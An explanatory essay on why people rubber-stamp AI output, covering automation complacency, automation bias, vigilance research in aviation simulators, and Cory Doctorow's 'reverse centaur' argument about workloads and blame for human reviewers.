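# Will people rubber-stamp AI output they cannot evaluate? Reverse centaurs and automation complacency

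## What it means to check a machine's work

Many organisations require a person to approve an automated system's work before it takes effect. For example, a doctor signs a scan report that software drafted, or a programmer clicks "allow" before a coding assistant runs a command. Engineers and regulators call this person a human in the loop, meaning someone who must review, approve or correct an automated system's output or actions. The approval protects people only if the reviewer would have rejected bad work.

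*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human corrections become material for further training. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The paper's test of effectiveness is whether harms become less likely or less severe, so a person's presence alone is not enough.

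### From doing a task to supervising it

Automation changes the worker's job from producing something to watching a machine produce it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the consequences for industrial plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, plus the duty to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

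Supervising removes much of what made the worker competent, even though it looks like the easier job. People who control a process by hand keep a mental picture of its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build that picture. A supervisor who must suddenly step in has no such preparation, and may also have lost the skill, since skills fade without use. Later writers call this gradual loss deskilling. As people become less able to do a task, they also become less able to judge whether it was done well.

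Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no obvious standard for checking its decisions. Bainbridge concluded that a person monitoring such a computer has "an impossible task". Part of the argument was that a person cannot follow a fast controller's calculations as they happen. A reviewer can read a letter drafted by a language model at leisure, but a reviewer who could not have written the letter still has no obvious standard for judging it.

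AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little direction, complicate checking because the person who approves each step is usually also the user who wants the job finished. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop attending to what they are permitting.

### The names of the failures

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires, so that its failures go unnoticed. For example, a driver might read messages while the car keeps itself in lane, and look up only after it has drifted out. But nobody calls a shopper complacent for trusting a supermarket till to add up correctly, so anyone who alleges complacency has to say how much checking should have been done.

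Automation bias means using a machine's advice instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. A person shows it when they proofread a letter by looking for the spell-checker's red underlines without reading the sentences. This can lead to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the writer types "form" for "from", sees no underline and sends the letter. A commission error is following the machine's wrong advice despite available evidence against it, as when the spell-checker suggests changing a client's surname from "Thorne" to "Throne" and the writer accepts, even though the client's business card is on the desk.

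The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers "to remain aware" of what it names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much (quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). The strength of this tendency seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both literatures in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that the two overlap, that attention plays a central part in each, and that they affect experts as well as novices.

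The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they keep watch. A night guard who would spot an intruder on the car-park camera at 1:10 may miss the same figure at 1:50. The decline can occur without automation. Norman Mackworth reported it in 1948 after having people watch a clock hand for occasional irregular movements. It matters for automation because supervising a reliable machine means watching for rare events.

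Rubber-stamping is approving output without a check that could have revealed an error. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an ordinary example in *Meaningful human involvement* (2026). A recruitment tool scores applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections rubber-stamped, so they count in law as solely automated decisions even though a human clicked the button. The manager may still have properly reviewed the greens.

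Approving a result without checking it is rubber-stamping even when the result is correct, as when a manager approves a hundred correct scores unread. People can also look as if they are checking when they are not. Bainbridge remarked that managers make operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Two errors in two hundred items

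Suppose a reviewer in an insurance office approves 200 letters a day, each drafted by an AI system in reply to a claim. If one per cent are wrong, two of the day's letters are wrong, and the reviewer does not know which ones or how many there are.

A manager who wants to know whether the review works will probably look first at the approval rate. Three very different reviewers might produce these figures:

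| Reviewer | Letters approved | Approval rate | Good letters rejected | Wrong letters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every letter and finds both errors | 198 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Reads nothing and rejects two letters at random | 198 | 99% | usually 2 | usually 2 |
| Reads nothing and approves everything | 200 | 100% | 0 | 2 |

The first two reviewers have identical approval rates, even though the one who rejects two letters at random will miss both errors on about 98 days in 100. Something close to random rejection is plausible in practice, since a reviewer may send back a couple of letters a day over a clumsy phrase or a missing comma and never open the policy. The third reviewer's approval rate differs from the perfect reviewer's by a single percentage point, and the third reviewer is also right about 99% of the letters, because 99% of them deserved approval. Telling careful review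 from none therefore requires checking what happened to the two wrong letters.

The office can't easily observe what happens to the wrong letters, because if it already knew which ones were wrong, it would not need the reviewer. It could have an expert re-examine a sample of approved letters, but when errors are rare, a small sample is nearly useless. In 200 approved letters, the expert would expect to find two wrong ones if the reviewer catches nothing and one if the reviewer catches half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The office could instead plant errors it already knows about. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, did this with X-ray images in the breast-screening service of an urban hospital. They added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed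 about as rare as the radiologists were used to.

Users of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably harmless and deserved approval, so the rate alone cannot confirm Anthropic's view that many users click by reflex. A planted error is better evidence because it shows how often people approve a command they should refuse, which a count of approvals cannot. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers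 were also working in a test environment where they had no code of their own to lose, so people guarding their own projects might do better.

Counting the errors a reviewer catches can overstate the reviewer's skill, because anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to the monitoring of AI, therefore uses two rates. H is the share of wrong items that the reviewer rejects, and F is the share of correct items that the reviewer rejects. The reviewer's ability to tell wrong from right is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. The reviewer's threshold for rejecting is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a higher value means more reluctance to reject.

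Suppose one reviewer stops half the wrong letters and 1% of the good ones, while another stops 84% of the wrong letters and 9% of the good ones. Both are about equally good at telling wrong letters from good ones (d′ is about 2.3). The second catches more errors only because they object more readily (c is about 0.2, against 1.2 for the first), and they also hold up about 18 good letters a day, compared with two for the first. Rarity itself seems to raise the threshold for objecting. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that when targets become scarce in visual search tasks, people miss more of them, chiefly because they demand more evidence before reporting one.

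### Four reasons a wrong item gets through

Suppose one of the two bad letters refuses a claim by citing an exclusion that isn't in the customer's policy, and the reviewer approves it. The approval has at least four possible causes, and the entry in the office's log will be the same for all of them.

The reviewer may have looked at the letter without paying attention, after a hundred and forty letters without a fault. Urging reviewers to concentrate is a poor remedy. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes Mackworth's experiments, in which a half-hour break, an interrupting telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline in vigilance, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

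The reviewer may instead have had too little time. A reviewer with 200 letters to check in an eight-hour day has two minutes and 24 seconds for each. If opening the policy and finding the clause takes six minutes, a reviewer who does it every time will finish 80 letters and leave 120 unchecked. The remedy is fewer letters or more reviewers. The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term "reverse centaur" for a worker in this position, who is made to assist a machine that sets the task and the pace.

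A third reviewer has the time but decides that checking is not worth the effort. At six minutes a check and one error in a hundred letters, finding each error takes ten hours on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong refusal costs and who bears the loss. A customer may lose thousands of pounds while the reviewer loses nothing. In this case the office would have to make checking quicker, for instance by displaying the cited clause beside the letter, or change what the reviewer stands to gain and lose.

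In the last case, the reviewer checks the policy but cannot tell whether the letter is correct. The clause is there in some form, and the reviewer does not know enough insurance law to see that it does not apply. With more time and diligence, the reviewer would still approve the letter, only more slowly. This reviewer needs expertise or better evidence, or the office needs a different reviewer.

The reasons can combine, and one can cause another. If a quota forces a reviewer to skim for months, the reviewer loses the knowledge that a proper check requires, and errors still get through after the office relaxes the quota. A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another, so an office that sees only the missed errors can easily choose the wrong remedy. Mitchell and colleagues therefore list separate measures: breaks and rotation to counter fatigue, assigning reviewers with the relevant expertise,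 and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

All four cases assume that the reviewer was free to say no. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) make that freedom an explicit condition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay focused on the task) and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who spots the false exclusion but cannot in practice stop the letter lacks the first of these, and being more attentive or skilled will not help.

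Researchers and critics of the AI industry disagree about the main cause of complacency. Some attribute it to human nature, especially the limits of attention, and others to incentives to work and deploy quickly, which leave people no time or reason to check.

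## Doctorow's argument: the worker as the machine's assistant

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction novelist and campaigner for the rights of technology users, blames careless review of AI output largely on the companies that sell AI and the employers that buy it. He distinguishes a centaur, a worker who gets help from a machine they direct, from a reverse centaur, a worker who assists the machine. A driver whose car beeps when another vehicle is in the blind spot is a centaur. Doctorow developed the contrast over five years, mostly on his blog, Pluralistic. He first used it to complain about the speed of warehouse work, and only later to explain why people approve bad output.

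### From the warehouse to the approval button

In February 2021 Doctorow wrote about Amazon's warehouses in *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI*, on Pluralistic. He took the word "centaur" from automation theorists, who used it for a person and a machine that together do more than either could alone, such as a chess grandmaster working with a chess program. He saw the opposite arrangement in the warehouses, where robots brought the shelves and people did the picking, which robots did badly. Citing Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times*, he reported that a worker who walked the aisles picked about 100 items an hour, while a worker in the automated system picked more than 300. "The problem here isn't automation, it's power," he wrote, and his remedy was a trade union. Verso credits him with the term "reverse centaur" on its page for his 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After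 AI*, but he traced both terms to automation theory in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025).

He extended the idea to delivery drivers in April 2022, in Pluralistic's *Revenge of the Chickenized Reverse-Centaurs*. "Chickenized" refers to American poultry farmers, who must sell to a single processor that dictates how they work and tells them the price only at the end. He wrote that Amazon's drivers work under cameras that track their eyes and faces while software enforces a quota. He admired drivers who fought back with their own software. The app Para showed DoorDash couriers the full pay for a job before they accepted it, and drivers in Indonesia used apps that faked their location to book rides without sitting in the traffic around railway stations. He argued that such tools turned the workers back into centaurs because they now decided what the software was for.

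In August 2023, Doctorow turned from workers like the picker and the driver to people who approve a machine's work. Microsoft's travel site had recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists and advised them to go "on an empty stomach". Microsoft blamed human error and denied that the AI had been unsupervised. In *Supervised AI isn't*, published on Pluralistic, Doctorow replied that such supervision was a fantasy, because people are "neurologically incapable" of staying vigilant for rare events. He argued that if the machine is nearly always right, someone who is supposed to check each decision before pressing the green button soon presses it without checking. He called this "automation blindness", which is roughly what researchers call automation complacency.

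In April 2024, Doctorow applied the argument to programmers in Pluralistic's *Humans are not perfectly vigilant*. He described how AI coding tools kept writing references to a library, a package of ready-made code, that did not exist. A security researcher published a harmless package under the invented name, and thousands of developers downloaded it. In his view, the programmers who were supposed to catch the mistake had become reverse centaurs, because the AI wrote the code at its own speed and left them to find its errors.

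That October, in the Pluralistic post *AI's "human in the loop" isn't*, he argued that a human reviewer makes a risky system look safe and then takes the blame when it fails. He drew on the policy scholar Ben Green's review of oversight policies. He also borrowed two terms for this role of the reviewer, Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone" and the writer Dan Davies's "accountability sink", an arrangement in which no one who could change a decision can be held responsible for it.

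Doctorow combined these ideas in a lecture at the University of Washington in December 2025, and published the text as Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*. He said many AI tools could suit centaurs, but companies create and fund them "for the express purpose of creating reverse-centaurs". The book followed in June 2026. In a passage that the law professor Daniel Solove quotes in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), Doctorow uses the distinction to explain why people disagree so sharply about AI tools. He suggests that the people who call a tool worse than useless have had it imposed on them, while the people who like it chose when and how to use it. Researchers could test this claim if they established whether people had chosen the tool before asking whether they liked it.

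### The argument in steps

Taken together, the texts make an argument with three premises and a conclusion in two parts:

1. People cannot stay vigilant for errors that rarely occur.
2. AI errors look like correct work.
3. AI pays for its buyers only if it cuts their wage bills.
4. Therefore employers will have fewer people review more output, and those people will miss errors and carry the blame for them.

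Doctorow's main illustration is a hospital that buys software to read X-rays. He would welcome an arrangement in which each radiologist still reads about 100 X-rays a day and the software gives an instant second opinion. When the software flags a tumour the radiologist may have missed, the radiologist looks again, even if the day's total falls to 98. But he expects a salesman to persuade the hospital to dismiss nine-tenths of its radiologists, saving $20 million a year, and pay half the savings to the AI company. The remaining radiologists would oversee the software's diagnoses and sign them, so a missed tumour would be their fault.

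The figures are invented, but they show how little time a reviewer has under the second arrangement. In an eight-hour day, a radiologist with 100 X-rays has four minutes and 48 seconds for each. If nine in ten radiologists leave and the number of patients stays the same, each remaining radiologist has 1,000 X-rays a day, or about 29 seconds per X-ray. Only clinical trials can show how either arrangement affects patients.

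An employer can have every item checked and still save money only if a proper check is quick enough. Suppose a person needs *t* minutes to do a task and *r* minutes to check the machine's version properly, the wage is *w* per minute, and the software costs *s* per item. Full checking saves money only if *wr* + *s* < *wt*. To dismiss nine workers in ten and still check everything, the employer needs *r* to be at most a tenth of *t*.

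Some tasks meet that condition easily. Doctorow praises a project at the Internet Archive, a digital library, in which AI finds the first page, last page and contents page of each journal in a mass of scanned microfiche. An operator now confirms the AI's choices instead of scrolling through every page. Checking takes a small fraction of the time the task used to take, so the Archive can save years of work without careless review. But if Doctorow is right that code is harder to review than to write, *r* may equal or exceed *t* for code, and thorough review then saves no time. In Pluralistic's *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed*, he similarly says that the robotaxi company Cruise needed 1.5 skilled monitors for each car, while an ordinary taxi needs one low-paid driver. His argument therefore applies to work that takes nearly as long to check as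 to do, a restriction he does not state.

### A human limit as well as an incentive

In 2021 Doctorow said the problem was power. By 2023 he was calling the failure to watch for rare events "an inescapable, biological aspect of human cognition", so he doesn't blame incentives alone. If the limit is inescapable, even a well-paid reviewer with a strong union and no quota will miss rare errors. In his account, incentives explain why employers design jobs that demand a vigilance people don't have.

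The remedy depends on the cause. Reviewers need more time and more say over their work if the trouble is overwork. If the trouble is biological, it is better to swap the roles, so that the machine monitors and the person judges. Doctorow's preferred hospital works this way: the radiologist reads first, and the software then checks for anything the radiologist missed.

But people who choose their tools freely still have biological limits. A driver who comes to trust the blind-spot alert may stop looking over their shoulder. A freelance programmer with no boss may still click "allow" by reflex, in a hurry to see the program run. Both are complacent even though they are centaurs by Doctorow's definition.

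### Guns, water bottles and rare errors

Doctorow's favourite evidence for the biological limit is airport screening. He says screeners at the US Transportation Security Administration are superb at spotting water bottles in X-ray images but miss nearly every gun and bomb that government testers smuggle through. He made this claim in 2023, 2024 and 2025 without giving a detection rate for either bottles or weapons, so it is an anecdote unless the official test results are presented with it.

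Even if the claim is true, it does not isolate the effect of rarity, because a tester hides a gun on purpose, while a passenger who forgets a bottle of water has not tried to hide it. Doctorow's explanation also mixes lack of practice with loss of vigilance. In the 2023 post he argued that the brain reuses the cells it no longer needs for an unpractised task, so screeners who see bottles all day become good at finding bottles. That describes a lack of practice, which an airport could remedy by planting fake weapons. Vigilance is sustained attention, and Mackworth's experiments with breaks and feedback showed that it responds to working conditions.

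"Inescapable" is therefore too strong. The visual search research that Caruso and colleagues describe better supports a more modest premise, that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This premise is enough for the rest of the argument.

### Do AI errors look like correct work?

Doctorow argues that a language model produces the most probable next word, so its mistakes are the ones that look most probable. For example, the invented library's name, "huggingface-cli", is what the real library would have been called if its developers had followed the usual naming convention. He writes that a human programmer's mistakes tend to be irregular and therefore noticeable, whereas the AI's mistakes come from extending regular patterns to cases that don't follow them.

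In the Washington lecture, Doctorow called such bugs "literally statistically indistinguishable" from working code. But he also said that a senior programmer might catch them, which would be impossible if they were truly indistinguishable. The bugs are hard to see for a reader who lacks a particular piece of knowledge.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google gave 18 current models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. An AI judge sorted the wrong answers, so the percentages are approximate. About 40% of the time when a model failed a question, its answer was a near miss, off by one or wrong in a single element. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise and overlooked the detail that mattered, which is the kind of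 error Doctorow describes. The tone of the answers gave little warning that they were wrong. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of the questions they failed, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%.

However, Kelly and colleagues attributed most of the wrong answers (73%) to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. People were most accurate on visual questions, where the models were least accurate. A reviewer can check an answer such as "four mugs" by counting the mugs in the picture, so these errors are camouflaged only from people who read the answer without looking at the picture.

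Doctorow's own habits as a centaur support this. When he wanted to find a remark he had heard on a podcast, he used a program to transcribe 30 hours of audio, searched the text, and then played the recording at that point to check it. He also describes a programmer who asks an AI for the code that controls a web page's layout and then opens the page in several browsers. Both users can quickly test the output without relying on the AI. The premise holds for work that lacks such a test.

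### Who saves money, and how

The premise about wages draws on how investors value AI companies. Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace With AI* (2026), a review by Anita Jain, recounts a calculation from the book. The United States has 32,000 radiologists with an average salary of $360,000. If their employers would pay AI companies 80% of those salaries for the same work, radiology is worth $9.2 billion a year to those companies. Doctorow suggests that a bank arrives at a value of $16 trillion for AI by repeating this calculation for every industry.

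That calculation describes what investors hope for, which differs from what a particular buyer needs. A hospital that reads 98 X-rays a day instead of 100 gives up 2% of its reading capacity and also pays for the software. It might well accept both in exchange for earlier detection, since hospitals do buy equipment that improves care even when it raises their costs.

Doctorow would answer that such customers are too few and pay too little. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), an interview about the book, he put the AI bubble at $1.4 trillion, double what it had been when he wrote the book. The premise plausibly describes what AI companies must promise their investors, but it isn't true of every company that buys AI.

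Doctorow's argument doesn't need the rule. An employer can keep every worker without cutting wages and still ask each of them to approve three times as much. Reviewers fall behind whenever output grows faster than the hours available for checking it, whether the employer has dismissed people or expanded.

### The summer reading list

In May 2025, American newspapers carried a summer supplement from the publisher Hearst with a reading list of 15 books. A chatbot had invented ten of them. The freelance writer whose name was on the list took the public blame and apologised.

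Jason Koebler, a journalist at 404 Media, noticed that the same man had written almost all of the 64-page supplement. As an intern, Koebler had worked on similar lists in a team of three, led by an experienced journalist and supported by a fact-checking department. Doctorow concluded that the freelancer had been doing the work of dozens of people, and that his real job was to be the AI's accountability sink.

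The case fits the part of the argument about workload and blame, but not the part about rare errors, since two-thirds of the titles were invented. Anyone who looked up three of the 15 at random would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one invented book. This would have taken a few minutes with a library catalogue and required no special vigilance or literary knowledge. The freelancer either had no time to check or decided not to bother.

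Doctorow admits he does not know whether anyone told the freelancer to use AI. If the freelancer chose to use it so he could take on more paid pages, he was, by Doctorow's definition, a centaur who made a poor choice. The published facts are consistent with either an impossible workload or an ordinary wish to save effort.

A person who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to look for it, so blame alone ought to produce more checking. To explain rubber-stamping, Doctorow has to combine blame with a workload that makes checking impractical. He also uses "accountability sink" for two different arrangements, both of which let the people who set them up escape blame. In one, the radiologist takes the blame for the software's mistakes. The other, which he described in the Salon interview as the most dangerous use of AI in warfare, lets commanders blame the machine for a bombing.

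### "AI can't do your job"

Since his April 2024 post about programmers, Doctorow has repeated the slogan that AI cannot do your job, but the people who sell it can still persuade your employer to fire you. The claim that AI cannot do your job needs checking against the models of late 2026.

Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants. When a model got credit for a group only if it answered all four variants correctly four times each, the average for the five fell to 86%. A model failed a group if even one of its 16 answers was wrong, so the 14% of groups failed is much higher than the error rate on a single try, which was about 3%.

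If the errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would answer all 16 questions correctly only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. A company that runs the model twice and compares the answers will miss such errors.

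Individual human raters, working without tools, also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right. The comparison with the models is rough because of how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only those that at least three of four raters had solved, which raises the human score, and that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which lowers the models' scores.

None of this measures performance in a job. The questions are elementary, and a typical one takes a person about a minute. On a much harder task, Kelly and colleagues point to AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. "AI can't do your job" is no longer credible as a general claim about ability, though it is more credible as a claim about reliability in work where a 3% error rate is unacceptable and nobody knows in advance which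 3% will be wrong.

Doctorow's argument depends on the AI being good, because his premise about vigilance concerns rare errors. An AI that could not do the work would make errors all the time, and reviewers would soon learn to look for them. In the lecture he imagined radiologists overseeing an AI that is "usually right, except when it's catastrophically wrong". That description fits his argument, and the evidence on current models, much better than the slogan does.

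### Critics, and the replies open to him

The technology writer Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, praised the idea of the reverse centaur and agreed that using a worker to absorb blame was "quite nasty". But he thought that Doctorow had misunderstood what AI is and where it is going. Miessler sees the delivery driver who serves an automated van as a step towards a van with no person in it, and expects most jobs to disappear permanently. He gave little evidence for the timing of this forecast. He argued that telling people the bubble will burst leaves them unprepared. He agrees with Doctorow about employers' motives and also expects companies to use as few workers as they can.

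Reviewers of the book were friendlier and raised fewer substantive objections. Quillette's *The Modern Mythology of AI* (2026), written by a former official in the US Department of Veterans Affairs, agreed that language models cannot do what their sellers claim and added that some businesses had already rehired workers they had dismissed. Jain called the book worthwhile "but not a seminal work". Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Enshittification Comes for AI*, a review from the University of Texas, describes it as an accessible introduction that "doesn't settle any of these debates".

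One of Doctorow's two replies to the charge that he underrates AI is that the buyer's belief matters more than the machine's ability. In the Salon interview, he argued that investors can profit as long as salespeople persuade bosses to fire their workers, even if the investors doubt that AI can do the work. This explains why companies buy bad systems, but not why they would keep them for years, unless the failures cost the companies little.

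Doctorow also cites Air Canada's chatbot, which gave passengers false information that cost them hundreds of dollars. By his account, only one passenger went through the long process of getting the money back. He concluded that a chatbot can fail at a worker's job and still save the company money if customers bear the cost of its mistakes. An employer in that position has no reason to pay for careful review. This is his best point about incentives, and it does not depend on any view of what language models are or will become.

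### If the AI is usually right

Part of Doctorow's argument fails if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. He wants workers and the public to resist together because he expects AI to give the public worse products. But if people working alone get three insurance letters in 100 wrong and the AI gets one wrong, customers are better off with the AI even if the reviewer approves everything unread. Doctorow recognizes this difficulty in the lecture, where he imagines someone worried about cancer who is sorry for the dismissed radiologists but cares more about cheap and plentiful scans.

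The rest of the argument holds in a narrower form. As an AI improves, its errors become rarer and each one takes longer to find. The insurance reviewer who needed ten hours to find each wrong letter would need 100 hours if only one letter in 1,000 were wrong. An employer who does not bear the consequences of the errors will not pay for those hours, but may still want a human signature because the law requires one or because it reassures customers. The reviewer then signs more work than anyone could check and is held responsible for the mistakes. This happens only where a proper check takes a large part of the time needed to do the task, where the employer controls the volume, and where the employer can pass the consequences of errors on to customers or to the reviewer. Under those conditions, the signature does not protect a customer whose claim is wrongly refused, even if the AI makes fewer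 mistakes than the people it replaced.

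## The view that complacency is a limit of human attention

Aviation psychologists can explain missed errors by people's limited attention, without blaming employers or software companies. They argue that people give most of their attention to tasks that need constant action and withdraw it from a machine that has been running smoothly. If they are right, volunteers with no boss, quota or money at stake should also miss a machine's failures, and so should experienced professionals. Researchers have tested both predictions in simulators since the late 1980s.

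### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to work on a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Each person used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target, managed the aircraft's fuel, and was responsible for a set of engine gauges. An automatic monitor usually detected and corrected engine malfunctions, but now and then it missed one, and the person had to notice the gauge and respond.

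For some people, the monitor caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The constant and changing monitors missed about the same number of malfunctions on average, so the main difference was whether people could get used to one level of performance.

People caught 33% of the malfunctions that an automated monitor missed when its reliability was constant, and 82% when its reliability varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly 100% of the malfunctions in both conditions.

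People missed failures when a steady monitor competed for attention with two tasks that needed constant action. Being busy can't alone explain this, because people with the changing monitor were just as busy. Automation alone can't either, because people with nothing else to do caught almost everything. Anyone who neglects the joystick sees the marker drift within seconds, while neglecting the gauges usually has no visible effect.

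The failures were not especially rare either. The worse monitor caught 56% of malfunctions and missed nearly half, and the 33% figure includes people who used it. If the two steady groups were the same size, people with the worse monitor caught at most 66% of its failures on average, even if people with the better monitor caught none. The psychologist Neville Moray later objected that the researchers had no standard for how often a sensible person would look at the gauges, so a low score was not necessarily a fault.

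In a real cockpit, an automatic system may work for months before it fails. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to this by having the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. Their experiment is the closest laboratory match to an office reviewer who meets one serious error after a long run of good letters.

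Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy also found a partial remedy, which they reported in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). They temporarily gave the automated task back to the person, either at a preset time or depending on how well the person was monitoring. Both versions improved people's monitoring of the automation. The researchers changed neither pay nor penalties, so the improvement is hard to explain by incentives alone.

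### Pilots, controllers and practice

Most people in the early experiments had no flying experience, so they might have missed failures that a professional would catch. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found that private pilots qualified to fly on instruments detected fewer engine malfunctions with an automatic alerting system than without one. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found the same pattern among experienced air traffic controllers, who were better at spotting a conflict between two aircraft unaided than with an aid that failed to report it.

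Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that simple practice does not overcome complacency. We would expect this if the problem is divided attention. Extra practice with the gauges teaches a person what a malfunction looks like, which helps only if the person is attending to the gauges when one occurs. But practice in a simulator lasts hours and rarely includes being badly caught out. A pilot who has had a real engine fail while the display showed nothing wrong may behave differently, and these experiments cannot rule that out.

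### A gauge in the line of sight

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, and people still monitored them poorly. In the 1993 experiment the gauges were at the edge, away from the joystick task in the middle, so the results could have meant that people did not look at them and that a better layout would solve the problem.

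Duley and colleagues (1997) went further and laid the gauges over the joystick task itself. Anyone following the marker had the gauges in their line of sight, but people still missed the automation's failures. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means looking at something without noticing it because your attention is on something else.

This is some of the best evidence for the attentional view. If people had been saving effort by looking at the gauges less often, putting the gauges where they were already looking should have helped a great deal. Interpreting a gauge still takes some effort, so the experiment does not rule out effort-saving altogether. But it does mean that an employer cannot confirm that reviewers checked a document by recording where they look or how long it stays open. For the same reason, displaying the policy clause beside a drafted letter does not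 ensure that the reviewer takes it in, even if they look straight at it.

### Following wrong advice

The experiments described so far concern omission errors. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who worked with NASA, studied what pilots do when a machine gives wrong advice.

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave pilots in a simulator ambiguous signs of an engine fire. Some pilots used a paper checklist, and others used an electronic one that pointed them towards the wrong engine. Of those with the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with paper. The situation was evidently confusing even without automated advice, but the advice tripled the error rate.

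In a later simulator study, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. When a message falsely reported an engine fire, every pilot shut down the engine, even though the other engine instruments showed nothing wrong. Making the pilots formally accountable for their performance did not significantly change it.

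A pilot might reasonably shut down an engine on a doubtful fire warning, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine but a fire can destroy the aircraft. The pilots' response still counts as a commission error because the instruments in front of them showed evidence against the warning. The electronic checklist is a clearer case, since shutting down the wrong engine leaves the aircraft flying on the damaged one.

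Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both kinds of error in one experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the same set-up. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

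The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. When the aid gave wrong advice, the students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, even though the correct answer was on the screen. Only one student never followed the wrong advice, and 23% followed it every time.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
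|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid therefore improved the students' overall score but made them worse at catching its mistakes. If each group's success rates stayed the same, the aid would do more harm than good only if it failed at more than about 20% of events. That calculation counts every event equally. In aviation or medicine, one missed failure may be worse than ten ordinary slips, so the aid might do more harm than good at a much lower failure rate.

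The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They expected it to miss almost one event in five, yet still failed to watch for the ones it missed. This fits the attentional view better than the idea that complacent people believe the machine is infallible.

Another result fits this view less well. If the aid had let students shift attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have followed the target more accurately than the students without an aid. Skitka found no significant difference in their accuracy, and the two groups reported equal effort.

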